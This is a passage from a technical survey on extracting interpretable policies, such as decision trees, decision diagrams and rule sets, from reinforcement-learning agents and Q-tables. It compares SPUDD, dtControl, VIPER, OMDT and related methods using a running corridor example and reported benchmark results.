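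### Solving the problem in compressed form

The algorithms above begin with a list of states, so they can't be used when there are too many states to list. Structured policy iteration, which Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt introduced in 1995, works with descriptions from the start. For each action and each state variable, a small decision tree gives the probability that the variable will be true after the action. The algorithm combines these trees with a reward tree to produce trees for the values and the policy.

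Trees have to duplicate instructions when different conditions lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a red, a blue or a green key can open the corridor's door. A tree tests for the three keys in turn, and each "yes" branch needs its own copy of the instructions for an agent with a key. If the instructions take ten tests, the three copies take thirty.

*SPUDD* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1999) replaced decision trees with algebraic decision diagrams, which store repeated instructions only once. To build one, we can start with a decision tree over yes-or-no variables that tests the variables in the same order on every path. We then merge identical parts and delete every test whose two answers lead to the same place. For a given order of variables, each function has exactly one fully reduced diagram, so a program can check whether two policies are the same by comparing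 their diagrams.

The SPUDD algorithm works as follows:

1. Use the diagram of immediate rewards as the first estimate of the values.
2. For each action, multiply this estimate by the diagrams for the probabilities of the variables' next values, and sum over those next values one variable at a time. This gives the expected future value in terms of the current variables.
3. Multiply the result by the discount factor and add the immediate reward.
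4. Take the maximum over all actions as the new estimate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no value changes by ε(1 − γ)/(2γ) or more.
6. Perform one more round, and replace each value in the final diagram with the actions that achieve it, including all ties.

The policy may fall short of the optimum by up to ε, which the user can make as small as desired. Calculations are done once per distinct value in the diagram instead of once per state. According to *Symbolic Generalization for On-line Planning* (2012), the computation an operation requires depends on the size of the diagrams, not the size of the state space.

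Hoey and colleagues tested the algorithm on a factory problem in which an agent shapes, paints and connects two objects. The table compares the number of tests in the value functions, using only yes-or-no variables:

| Problem | States | Tree | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| factory | 131,072 | 9,513 | 828 |
| factory1 | 2,097,152 | 44,304 | 2,169 |
| factory2 | 4,194,304 | 44,304 | 2,169 |
| factory3 | 33,554,432 | 193,318 | 4,711 |
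| factory4 | 268,435,456 | too large to compute | 7,431 |

The problems factory1 and factory2 differ only by one irrelevant variable, which doubles the number of states but leaves the diagram unchanged. The comparison between trees and diagrams slightly favours the diagrams, because the tree-based program could also handle variables with three values. When it used them, its tree for factory3 had 138,056 tests, still 29 times as many as the diagram.

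Fixing the order of variables can make a diagram larger. Some functions need exponentially larger diagrams than trees, and for others the reverse is true. In factory3, a tree with the diagram's fixed order would have had 242,840 leaves, compared with 193,319 for the tree with a free order. Sharing identical parts reduced the diagram's size by far more than the fixed order increased it.

Hoey and colleagues also designed a problem, EXPON, on which compression fails. It has up to twelve true-or-false variables, each with an action that makes it true and all lower variables false, and only the state with all variables true earns a reward. The optimal policy passes through all the states in binary counting order. Every state has a different value, so the value diagram for twelve variables needs 4,096 end points. SPUDD was slower than an ordinary table on this problem, though by less than a factor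 of ten.

But a binary counter always switches on the lowest digit that is off, so the policy Hoey and colleagues describe can be written with at most twelve tests, even though its value function doesn't compress at all. The corridor is a smaller example of this, with six values and one test.

### Turning a finished table into a tree

SPUDD needs an environment model in a suitable form, whereas the dtControl programs need only a finished policy or controller and named state variables. *dtControl* (2020) introduced the first of these programs as a way to convert formally verified controllers into decision trees without losing their guarantees.

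Ashok and colleagues describe the procedure as a recursion. If all states in the table have the same set of actions, the program returns a leaf with that set. Otherwise it chooses a predicate, splits the table into the states where the predicate is true and those where it is false, and repeats the procedure on each part. It usually picks the predicate with the lowest impurity, a measure of how mixed the actions remain after the split.

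The default measure is entropy, which is 1 for an even mixture of two actions and 0 if there is only one. The corridor table starts at 1. The possible first tests leave these averages, with each part weighted by its number of states:

| First test | Average entropy afterwards |
|---|---|
| has the key | 0 |
| cell ≤ 1 | 0.81 |
| cell ≤ 2 | 0.92 |
| cell ≤ 3 | 0.81 |

The program therefore chooses the key and stops. In larger problems, choosing the best test at each step can miss the smallest tree, but finding that tree is NP-complete. dtControl continues until the tree reproduces every row, whereas most tree-learning programs stop early and accept some errors.

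### Predicate decision diagrams

Decision diagrams could shorten these trees by sharing parts, but ordinary ones test only yes-or-no variables, so a program has to write numbers in binary and test their digits. The resulting diagrams can be small but meaningless. With the alternating numbering of the corridor, the last binary digit determines the action, so one test is enough, but a reader learns nothing about the key from "the state number is odd".

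Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, keep the readable tests and add sharing. Their program builds a tree with dtControl and treats each predicate in the tree as a yes-or-no variable. It puts the predicates in a fixed order, merges identical parts, and tries to improve the order by swapping neighbouring predicates. It then removes contradictory paths, such as one that requires x to be greater than 2 but not greater than 0.

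The last step uses states that cannot occur. In the corridor, the agent never has to act in cell 1 without the key or in cell 4 with it. A diagram that can test the key and two binary digits encoding the cell needs five tests if it must give "no action" for these two combinations, but only one if it may give any action there.

Chakraborty and colleagues applied the method to 25 controllers. This selection shows the number of tests, without leaves:

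| Controller | States | Diagram over binary digits | Tree | Predicate diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| triangle-tireworld.9 | 48 | 38 | 13 | 13 |
| rectangle-tireworld.11 | 241 | 259 | 240 | 240 |
| blocksworld.5 | 1,124 | 4,043 | 617 | 796 |
| cdrive.10 | 1,921 | 6,151 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| elevators.a-11-9 | 14,742 | 6,790 | 8,163 | 5,555 |
| 10rooms | 26,244 | 1,102 | 8,648 | 344 |
| echoring.MaxOffline1 | 104,892 | 48,765 | 934 | 970 |
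| cruise-latest | 295,615 | 2,115 | 493 | 476 |
| pnueli-zuck.5 | 303,427 | 59,217 | 85,685 | 72,192 |
| traffic_30m | 16,639,662 | 4,522 | 6,286 | 2,350 |

On average, the predicate diagrams were 16% smaller than the trees. Most of this reduction comes from 10rooms, and without it the average falls to about 4%. Of the 25 diagrams, eight were smaller than the tree, eight the same size and nine larger. The comparison with binary digits is less certain, because an appendix lists smaller diagrams for some controllers, including one with 149 nodes for 10rooms.

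The smallest example in the table illustrates successful extraction. In triangle-tireworld, a car drives through a network of roads and gets a flat tyre on each stretch with probability 0.5. Spare tyres are at three locations. Chakraborty and colleagues could summarise the 13 tests as two instructions, which are to take the spare tyre at each location and to follow one particular route.

Compression fails completely for rectangle-tireworld, whose tree has 241 leaves for 241 states. Ashok and colleagues explain that this happens when a controller uses many different actions, since states with different actions cannot share a leaf. The larger controllers often compress well but are still too large to read. The diagram for pnueli-zuck has 72,192 tests, which is less than a quarter of the number of rows in the table. Only nine of the 25 controllers needed fewer than 100 tests, whether as trees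 or as predicate diagrams.

Sharing becomes more useful as a problem with repeated parts grows. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on a protocol in which identical processes pass tokens. With 10 processes, the policy had 1,023 states and its diagram had 517 nodes. With 17 processes, the policy had 131,071 states and its diagram had 34,572 nodes, and more than 80% of those nodes had at least two incoming connections. Adding the 17th process still increased the number of nodes by 84%.

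### Using the freedom among permitted actions

Much larger reductions are possible when a controller permits several actions in a state and the tree has to give only one of them. Such a tree can put a state that allows braking and neutral in the same leaf as one that allows only braking, while a tree that reproduces every permitted action must separate them. dtControl 2.0 offers this option by no longer splitting a part of the table once all its states share a permitted action.

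The choice of tests should take this freedom into account. The first version of dtControl selected the most frequent permitted action in each state, then looked for a test that separated the selected actions. Ashok and colleagues use a small grid to show how this can produce an unnecessary test. All states in the left column permit a, all states in the right column permit b, and four of the six states also permit c. Selecting c wherever possible leads to two tests, but one test on the column is enough. dtControl 2.0 instead evaluates each test by how many permitted actions the states on each side have in common.

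The next table compares trees that preserve every permitted action, as reported by Chakraborty and colleagues, with the smallest trees that Ashok and colleagues obtained when one action per state was enough. Both columns count all nodes, including leaves:

| Controller | States | All permitted actions | One permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| cartpole | 271 | 253 | 7 |
| 10rooms | 26,244 | 17,297 | 7 |
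| helicopter | 280,539 | 6,339 | 123 |
| cruise-latest | 295,615 | 987 | 3 |
| dcdc | 593,089 | 271 | 5 |
| traffic_30m | 16,639,662 | 12,573 | 97 |

Some of the difference may arise because Chakraborty and colleagues used only tests that compare a single variable with a threshold. The option also doesn't always help enough, since a controller for a truck with a trailer still needed 31,499 nodes.

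These trees keep the controllers' safety guarantees but can lose other qualities. The three-node tree for cruise control brakes until the car reaches its minimum speed. The car never hits the one in front, but the tree does nothing to meet the controller's second objective of staying close to it.

Goals that the agent has to reach need more care when rewards are not discounted. In the corridor, all twelve Q-values would then be 10, so every action would count as optimal. The program could return a single leaf labelled "left", although an agent that always goes left never reaches the door. A discount factor below 1 prevents this, because the agent then loses no value by taking actions that are exactly tied for best, however often it takes them. For undiscounted goals, Ashok and colleagues recommend permitting only actions that make progress towards the target.

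Many of the controllers that Ashok and colleagues tested came from Storm, a model-checking program that exported only one action per state. They predicted that exporting all the optimal actions would produce smaller trees. Kinská and colleagues connected dtControl directly to Storm, so the new version starts with several optimal actions in each state and can omit decisions that do not affect the result. They report trees at least ten times smaller than dtControl 2.0's on some problems, with no loss of performance. The strongest competing program, dtNESt, shrinks dtControl's trees by searching for smaller replacements for their parts. On 23 of 38 benchmarks, the new trees were at most half the size of dtNESt's.

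In their example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. Each move has a 10% chance of sending it south instead. dtControl 2.0 needs 33 nodes for the optimal controller. The new version needs 21, partly because it leaves out the squares on the western edge, which the robot never enters when it acts optimally. The smaller tree is guaranteed to have the same probability of success, but only from the starting square, so a robot placed on the western edge may do worse. If the user accepts a loss of 0.001 in the probability of success, five nodes are enough.

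## Finding small decision trees that keep most of the reward

For the robot on the hillside, accepting a tiny loss of reward cut the tree from 21 nodes to five. A method that may give up some reward can ignore distinctions that barely affect it, and its user can fix the size of the tree in advance. If a good policy already exists, a program can train a tree of that size to imitate it. If there is an environment model, a solver can search for the one that earns the most reward. Without either, an agent has to learn the tree from the rewards it receives.

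### Imitating a good policy

Imitation turns the problem into supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. The original policy, called the teacher, labels states with actions, and a standard algorithm fits a tree, called the student, to these examples. The simplest version records only the teacher's runs, so the student has no examples for states it reaches only through its own mistakes.

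DAGGER, which Ross and colleagues published in 2011, solves this by letting the student act and labelling the states it reaches with the teacher's actions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built VIPER on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Run the teacher several times and record every state it visits, together with its action there.
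2. Draw a new sample from the records, choosing each state s with a probability proportional to V\*(s) − min over a of Q\*(s, a), which is the cost of the worst action in s.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Run the tree, label the states it visits with the teacher's actions, and add them to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, test all the trees, and return the best one.

The weights in step 2 come from the rule, already used for the corridor, that a policy's value loss is the discounted sum of the one-step losses along its own path. If ℓ(s) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π(s)) is the one-step loss of a student π in state s, the rule is

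V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ ℓ(s₀) + γ ℓ(s₁) + γ² ℓ(s₂) + … ]

Bastani and colleagues prove this for episodes of fixed length without discounting, and the same short proof works here. Each one-step loss is the value of the current state minus the sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state. When we add these losses up along a path, the intermediate values cancel, and only the value of the first state and the rewards remain.

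For example, the wrong entry for cell 2 without the key lowers the return by only 1.3851 each time the agent follows it, but the agent follows it every second move and so loses the state's whole value of 7.29.

VIPER cannot weight states by ℓ(s) itself, because ℓ(s) depends on the action chosen by a tree that has not been trained yet. It instead weights each state by the reward lost by taking the worst action. With two actions, this is exactly the reward lost by a mistake, but with more actions it can be far too high. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, VIPER gives the state a weight of 10, although choosing the second-best action loses only 0.1.

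Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on the value loss for a more general version of the algorithm, but the proof relies on a property that decision trees lack. VIPER itself therefore has no guarantee, and the corridor shows how it can fail. Suppose the vocabulary contains only the cell number and the tree may use only one test. Three such trees match the optimal policy in four of the six states, and no other matches it in more than three. The teacher makes one run from each starting state, and then the tree with the smallest error does the same. Every run stops after at most ten moves. The weighted error in the table is the total weight of the recorded states in which a tree disagrees with the teacher.

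| Tree | Average reward | Weighted error on the teacher's runs | Weighted error after adding the student's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in cell 1, otherwise left | 0 | 19.95 | 29.07 |
| Right in cells 1 and 2, otherwise left | 0 | 15.56 | 22.64 |
| Right in cells 1 to 3, otherwise left | 4.52 | 6.65 | 26.73 |

On the teacher's runs, the third tree has the smallest error and earns the highest reward this vocabulary allows. Without the key, it moves the agent back and forth between cells 3 and 4, which adds 29 records of these two states to the data. With these records included, the second tree has the smallest error, although it earns nothing. VIPER would still return the third tree, because it tests the trees from all rounds. But the extra data made the imitation worse, because no tree in this vocabulary can match the teacher's actions in cell 3 both with and without the key.

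When a tree can represent a good policy, the weights help a great deal. Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network to play the Atari game Pong and extracted trees that use named quantities such as the position and velocity of the ball. They recorded the smallest tree, counting leaves, that reached a given score:

| Score in Pong (−21 to 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
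| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Earning the last point in Pong takes 642 additional nodes. In a version of Cart-Pole where the cart also has to move to the right, a tree with one test earned a perfect score. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree earned 4,014 against the neural network's 4,189, or 96% of the reward, but it had 9,757 nodes, far too many to read.

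*MAVIPER* (2022), which describes VIPER as a popular algorithm, adapts it to problems with several agents.

### Computing the best tree from an environment model

A program that knows the environment model can maximise the reward itself instead of the similarity to a teacher. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, do this with a method called OMDT. It starts from a standard way of solving MDPs by linear programming, which means maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. The variable x(s, a) measures how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less:

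maximise Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ leads from s′ to s, and the last sum runs over all pairs of s′ and a′. The constraint requires the agent to leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there, after discounting.

In the corridor, with all six starting states equally likely, the optimal policy acts in cell 4 without the key 1/6 = 0.167 times. It acts in cell 3 without the key 0.167 + 0.9 × 0.167 = 0.317 times. Repeating this calculation for the remaining states gives 0.781 for the last one, cell 3 with the key. Only the move from that state earns the reward of 10, so the policy is worth 0.781 × 10 = 7.81.

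So far, the program allows any policy. Vos and Verwer add yes-or-no variables that force the policy to be a tree of fixed size. Each branching point uses exactly one test, each state follows the test results to one leaf, and each leaf gives exactly one action. The variable x(s, a) must be zero unless the leaf for s gives action a. They calculate the outcome of every possible test in every state beforehand, so the user can choose any predicates as tests.

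The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial solvers can handle. As it runs, a solver keeps the best tree it has found and an upper bound on the reward of any tree of that size. The tree is provably optimal once its reward reaches this bound. If the user stops the solver early, a better tree of that size could add at most the difference between the two. In the corridor with only the cell number, the solver would return a tree worth 4.52 and prove it optimal, so the user would know to look for another predicate.

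Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 MDPs, using trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests and eight leaves. They computed an optimal teacher for VIPER and gave each method up to two hours on one processor core. A score of 0 is the reward of a random policy, and 1 is the best possible reward without any limit on size. This is a selection:

| Problem | States | VIPER score | OMDT score | VIPER time | OMDT time to prove optimality |
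|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 74 s | 2 s |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,254 s | 2,533 s |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 196 s | over 2 hours |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1,999 s | 50 s |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,248 s | 408 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 21 s | over 2 hours |

OMDT scored higher than VIPER on eight of the 13 problems, equalled it on three and scored lower on two. It proved its tree optimal on seven problems. Seven tests were enough to come close to the unrestricted optimum on eight problems, including a navigation task in a 5-by-5-by-5 space for which a lossless tree from dtControl needed 68 tests.

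Vos and Verwer explain VIPER's low scores using the example of the frozen lake, a slippery grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. On the 12-by-12 grid, the optimal teacher often crosses the right-hand side. VIPER uses some of its few leaves to copy the teacher there, but an agent following the small tree never gets that far. The remaining leaves are too few to avoid the holes on the left-hand side, where the agent is. OMDT uses its leaves only for places that its own policy reaches. More computing time would not help VIPER, because its examples come from a policy too complicated for the tree.

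VIPER has trouble with the XOR problem for a different reason. The right action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, so neither condition is informative alone. VIPER's tree-fitting algorithm picks one test at a time, which makes such a pair hard to find. A better tree-fitting algorithm could correct this while still using imitation.

Exact optimisation is hard to scale. The optimisation program for tic-tac-toe has 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints, and solving time can grow exponentially with these numbers. *SPOT* (2025) presents another method that optimises trees directly, and reports optimal or nearly optimal trees for problems on which OMDT fails or takes far too long.

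Deductive synthesis, which researchers applied to decision-tree policies in 2025, speeds up the search by ruling out many trees at once. For example, the only way to earn the reward in the corridor is to move right from cell 3 with the key, so a program can discard every tree that gives "left" in that state, whatever the tree does elsewhere. More generally, the program can calculate the most an agent could earn if it chose freely wherever a family of trees leaves the action open. If that is less than the best known tree earns, the program can skip the whole family.

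### Learning a tree from reward alone

An agent with no teacher and no environment model can grow a tree while it learns. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) starts with a single leaf covering all states, with one Q-value per action. For each possible test, the leaf also keeps separate estimates for the states on either side. The algorithm adds a test only if the estimated gain in reward, weighted by how often the agent visits the leaf, exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly while no test is added and returns to its initial value after each new test, so the estimates have time to settle.

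Larry Pyeatt's earlier method adds a test when the history of Q-values in a leaf looks like a mixture of two distributions. This rule tends to add tests that don't change the policy. In the corridor, all six states have different values, so the method could keep splitting long after a test for the key has determined every action.

Roth and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Pyeatt's method produced trees that averaged 194 nodes and a reward of −75.7. Conservative Q-Improvement averaged 20 nodes and −18.6. With settings chosen for small size, it averaged seven nodes and −27.2 over ten runs, one of which failed. The other nine runs averaged about −18.8, so most of the 20 nodes were unnecessary. These results come from a single environment. Conservative Q-Improvement also never removes tests that turn out to be unnecessary.

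Another approach fixes the tree's shape and makes the tree differentiable, so that an agent can train it like a neural network. Graf and Emami's trees for cooling a house were of this kind. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) define each test as a sigmoid of a weighted sum of all the features. To make the trained tree readable, they keep only the feature with the largest weight in each test and the most probable action in each leaf.

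This last step can change the policy. Suppose a test checks whether 0.6 × angle + 0.5 × velocity > 0.3. The simplified test is angle > 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. At an angle of 0 and a velocity of 1, the original test is true, since 0.5 is greater than 0.3, but the simplified test is false. Silva and colleagues report that their simplified trees earned up to seven times as much reward as trees trained on batches of data. Vos and Verwer ran the method on their MDPs but left it out of the comparison because it did no better than a random policy.

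According to Kohler and colleagues, two later methods, DTPO (Vos and Verwer, 2024) and SYMPOL (Marton and colleagues, 2025), also train trees of fixed shape with the deep reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Marton and colleagues found that direct training often needs stabilizing measures, such as changing the amount of data per update, to match imitation.

### Turning tests into actions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) avoids special tree-growing algorithms by changing the problem the agent solves. The agent can either make an ordinary move or perform a test such as "cell ≤ 2", which incurs a small penalty and leaves the environment unchanged. It stores the test results as lower and upper bounds on each feature. These bounds return to their widest values after every ordinary move, so the agent has to test again before the next decision.

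If the agent chooses its actions from the bounds alone, its policy is a decision tree. The widest bounds correspond to the root, each test to a branching point and each ordinary move to a leaf. A simple procedure can therefore write out the tree after training, even if a neural network represented the policy.

The penalty determines how large a tree is worthwhile. In the corridor, the one-test tree earns 7.81, and "always right", which needs no test, earns 4.52. Under the optimal policy, the agent makes an average of 2.97 moves, again counting later moves for less, and each move needs one test. If tests cause no further discounting, the one-test tree is better when the penalty is below (7.81 − 4.52) / 2.97 ≈ 1.1.

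Ordinary Q-learning cannot learn this tree just by using the bounds as states. Suppose the agent has tested for the key and does not have it. Neither "left" nor "right" earns a reward, and after either move the agent again knows nothing. Both moves therefore lead to the same entry in its table and get the same Q-value. The agent has no reason to prefer "left", although only "left" leads to the key.

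Topin and colleagues recognised that the usual update fails here, so they add a second Q-function that has access to the full state and use it to evaluate moves during training. From cell 2 without the key, this function can assign a higher value to arriving in cell 1 than in cell 3. The tree still depends only on the bounds, so the second function is not needed after training.

In one of their tests, the agent had to make an item that required other items first. Their method and VIPER both reached the best possible reward, but their method's trees had average depths of about 4, while VIPER's had depths of about 6. Another test used a three-lane road whose slowest lane had no potholes. When the tree was too shallow to time lane changes around the potholes, their method learned to stay in the slow lane. VIPER earned less because it still imitated a teacher that changed lanes at the right moments,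 which a shallow tree could not do.

### Why even a one-test tree can be hard to learn

Kohler and colleagues examined this approach on a much smaller problem, a two-by-two grid. The agent can move in four directions. Once it reaches the bottom right cell, it stays there and earns a reward of 1 for every further move. One test is enough for an optimal tree, which moves the agent right if it is in the left column and down otherwise.

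They show that learning a tree this way is the same as learning a memoryless policy for a partially observable MDP. In such a problem, the agent receives an observation that may leave out part of the environment's state. Here, the observation consists of the bounds. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. An agent that remembered earlier observations could often work out which state it was in, but its policy would no longer be a decision tree over the current state.

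This connection explains several difficulties:

- Finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, even with a complete environment model.
- A policy that acts at random can be better than any deterministic one. In the grid, an agent that never tests and chooses between "right" and "down" by tossing a coin always reaches the goal eventually.
- The value of an observation depends on which states it hides and how often the agent is in each of them. Changing the action for one observation alters these frequencies, and with them the values of the others.

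In a first experiment, Kohler and colleagues varied the reward for performing a test between 0 and 1, the range in which the one-test tree is optimal. They ran each of six algorithms 100 times for each of 100 reward values. The most common result was a tree without tests, which always makes the same move. With a reward of 0.5 per test, the tree without tests is worth 49.75 and the one-test tree 73.9, but Q-learning produced the tree without tests almost every time. Algorithms that used the full state during training, as Topin and colleagues recommend, found the one-test tree more often.

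A second experiment kept the reward for a test at 0.5 and covered many combinations of learning rates, exploration rates and other settings, with ten runs of a million steps per combination. Q-learning found the one-test tree in about 3% of runs. With access to the full state, it found an optimal policy in about 50% of runs, both in the original grid and in the version with tests as additional actions, so the additional actions are not the main obstacle.

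As a control, the researchers used a classification problem with four data points. The agent labels one point, earns a reward if the label is correct, and then receives another point at random. Q-learning, the closely related Sarsa, and a policy gradient method all consistently learned optimal trees. The agent's labels do not affect which point comes next, so the probability of each point given the test results is fixed. The bounds therefore work as ordinary states despite the information they leave out.

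Kohler and colleagues conclude that partial observability is the main cause of the failures. The control task alone would not establish this, because it also removes every delayed consequence of an action. The comparison within the grid is stronger evidence, because the moves and their consequences are the same and only the information differs.

For ordinary Q-learning, the grid has the same flaw as the corridor. The reward depends on the cell, not the direction of the move, and after every move the agent again has no information. A one-step update therefore gives it no reason to prefer any direction. The 3% largely reflects this mismatch and is weak evidence about methods such as Conservative Q-Improvement, in which the next leaf depends on where the agent has gone.

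The 3% success rate averages over good and bad settings, so it doesn't describe a carefully tuned agent. With their best settings, the versions of Q-learning and Sarsa that used the full state during training succeeded in all ten runs. Finding these settings took hundreds of trials on a problem whose answer was already known.

The grid differs from the original proposal in how it treats tests. Topin and colleagues penalize tests slightly and give them a separate discount factor close to 1. Kohler and colleagues discount tests like moves, so testing halves the rate at which the agent collects rewards at the goal, and they have to reward tests to make the one-test tree optimal. It is unclear how much this change affected learning.

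Because every policy's value is known in a four-cell grid, an experiment there can prove that a method fails on an easy problem, but it cannot show how often the method fails elsewhere. Kohler and colleagues therefore also tried to reproduce the Cart-Pole results of Topin and colleagues, who had reported averages above 198, out of a maximum of 200, for trees of depth 2. In the reproduction, the best version averaged 139, and its best tree scored 175. A typical tree obtained by imitation scored 185, and the best one from VIPER scored 200. The two experiments may have limited tree depth differently. Topin and colleagues describe forbidding further tests after a set number, whereas Kohler and colleagues tried ending the episode or applying a penalty.

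Imitation was not completely reliable on the four-cell grid either. All moves are equally good at the goal, and the result depended on how the teacher broke this tie. VIPER almost always found the optimal one-test tree when the teacher chose at random. When the teacher always took the first action in the list, it usually went left at the goal, so its policy contained three different actions, which a tree with two leaves cannot reproduce.

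Kohler and colleagues nevertheless advise researchers to focus on imitation or on trees of fixed shape, and they consider further attempts to overcome partial observability unpromising. The evidence supports this as practical advice for the approach they tested, but it does not show that learning trees from reward must fail.

### Choosing a method for a table

Learning a tree from reward alone offers little when a finished Q-table can already serve as the teacher. Its main advantage is that it avoids copying a policy too complicated for a small tree, but exact optimisation also avoids this if the environment model is known. For a few hundred states, OMDT is the best choice because its upper bound on reward also shows whether a larger tree or a better predicate could help.

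With thousands of states, imitation is more practical. On tic-tac-toe, VIPER scored 0.80 in 21 seconds, while OMDT reached only 0.43 in two hours. The two can be combined, since many solvers accept a known solution as a starting point. Starting from VIPER's tree would guarantee a score of at least 0.80, and the solver could then improve the tree or tighten the upper limit on the achievable score.

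Without a model of the environment, small trees can be found only by imitation or by learning from reward. VIPER has to run each new tree, so it needs a simulator or the real environment. When the teacher rates several actions equally, VIPER's user should choose the one that helps keep the tree small, and should compare trees by the reward they earn instead of their agreement with the teacher. Even then, a low score may mean either that no small tree is good or that VIPER failed to find a good one. Vos and Verwer leave combining their upper bounds with methods that need only a simulator to future work.

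## Extracting rules, automata, programs and environment models

A decision tree works well when the best action depends on a few features of the current state. It becomes clumsy when the same action can have several separate reasons. Suppose a car should brake if A and B hold, or if C and D hold. Two short rules cover this, but a tree has to repeat the tests for C and D on two branches, for six tests in all. Trees also have no loops and no memory, so they cannot describe an agent whose next action depends on earlier events. Rules, automata and programs avoid these limits in different ways.

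### Early rules and plans from Q-learners

In the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Ron Sun and his colleagues extracted rules from Q-learning agents with CLARION, a system that combined a Q-learner with a set of explicit rules. When an action turned out well, CLARION wrote a rule with the current state as its condition. It then tried broader conditions, kept those that continued to succeed, and narrowed those that failed. In the corridor, a successful move could produce the rule "in cell 3 with the key, go right". Extending the rule to cells 1 and 2 works, but dropping the key from the condition does not. Early in training, however, the Q-values that help define success are unreliable.

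Sun and Chad Sessions later extracted plans, which are sequences of actions. Their method searches forward from a starting state, uses the learned values to choose promising actions, and keeps only a few candidate sequences at a time. For an agent in cell 4 without the key, the plan is to go left three times and then right three times. The agent can follow this plan without observing anything, but it cannot recover if a move fails. If each move had a 10% chance of leaving the agent where it was, the plan would succeed only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time, whereas an agent following the table would eventually reach the door.

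### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. For a policy, the examples come from traces, which record the states an agent visited and the actions it took.

Suppose a learner wants a rule for "left" and has seen the first four moves of an optimal agent that started in cell 4 without the key. The agent went left in cells 4, 3 and 2, which gives three positive examples. It then went right in cell 1 with the key, which gives one negative example. CN2, a classic rule-learning algorithm, can rate candidate rules by their weighted relative accuracy:

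(share of examples covered) × (share of positives among those covered − share of positives overall)

"Go left if the cell is 2 or higher" covers three of the four examples, all of them positive, so it scores 0.75 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.19. "Go left without the key" covers the same examples and gets the same score. If the learner happens to choose the rule about cells, with "go right" as the default, the agent will move back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever.

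In the last two moves of the trace, the agent went right in cells 2 and 3 with the key, so the rule wrongly covers both states. The rule's score over all six examples is 5/6 × (3/5 − 1/2) = 0.08. Adding the condition "without the key" excludes both states and raises the score to 0.25. The condition about cells is then unnecessary, and a learner that prunes its rules will drop it, leaving "go left without the key".

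The same problem occurs in larger tasks. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues extracted ten readable rules from a neural policy for a Mario game, but an agent following the rules did badly because they made it jump too often. The researchers then collected states where the rules and the policy differed, and added conditions to the rules responsible. The refined list earned about as much reward as the original policy, though it was considerably longer.

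Their version of CN2 also lets several actions count as correct in the same state. In a constructed example where many points had two acceptable labels, this shortened the list from seven rules to three.

Extracted rules can also help an agent that is still learning. In the tabular method that Veronese (2026) summarises in *Neuro-Symbolic Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, the program FastLAS repeatedly learns logical rules from batches of the agent's experience. The rules make some actions more likely during exploration, without changing the rewards. Q-learning can still converge with this bias as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Veronese reports faster convergence and significantly higher returns, but she gives no figures in her summary. The method also needs a translation from states to high-level concepts before it can learn rules. She notes that researchers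 lack principled ways to measure how faithfully such rules describe a policy.

### Rule ensembles that predict Q-values

In *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) learn a separate set of weighted rules for each action in place of a Q-table. An action's estimated Q-value is the sum of the weights of its rules whose conditions hold in the current state. During training, the program repeatedly removes the rule with the smallest weight, recalculates the other weights, and adds the rule that is expected to bring the largest improvement.

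The researchers compared ensembles of ten rules with Q-tables and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Environment | Q-table | Rule ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −148.99 | −147.65 |
| Cliff Walking | −13.00 | −13.00 |
| Taxi | 10.60 | −21.49 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| Postman, 4 by 4 | 34.83 | 34.25 |
| Postman, 5 by 5 | 35.75 | 32.51 |
| Postman, 7 by 7 | 28.23 | 28.60 |

The ensembles had higher averages than the tables in two environments, but both differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure on Taxi to the fixed number of rules. An ensemble also has to approximate the Q-values, which can be much harder to compress than the policy, as in the corridor.

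The weights are easy to misread. In Blackjack, one rule subtracts 0.538 from the value of sticking when the player has at most 20 and the dealer shows at least 9. This reflects only that the dealer may well win. Yang and colleagues interpret it as a reason to take another card, but doing so could be worse than sticking. A reader has to add up the weights of all active rules for each action before comparing the two.

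### Neural DNF-MT

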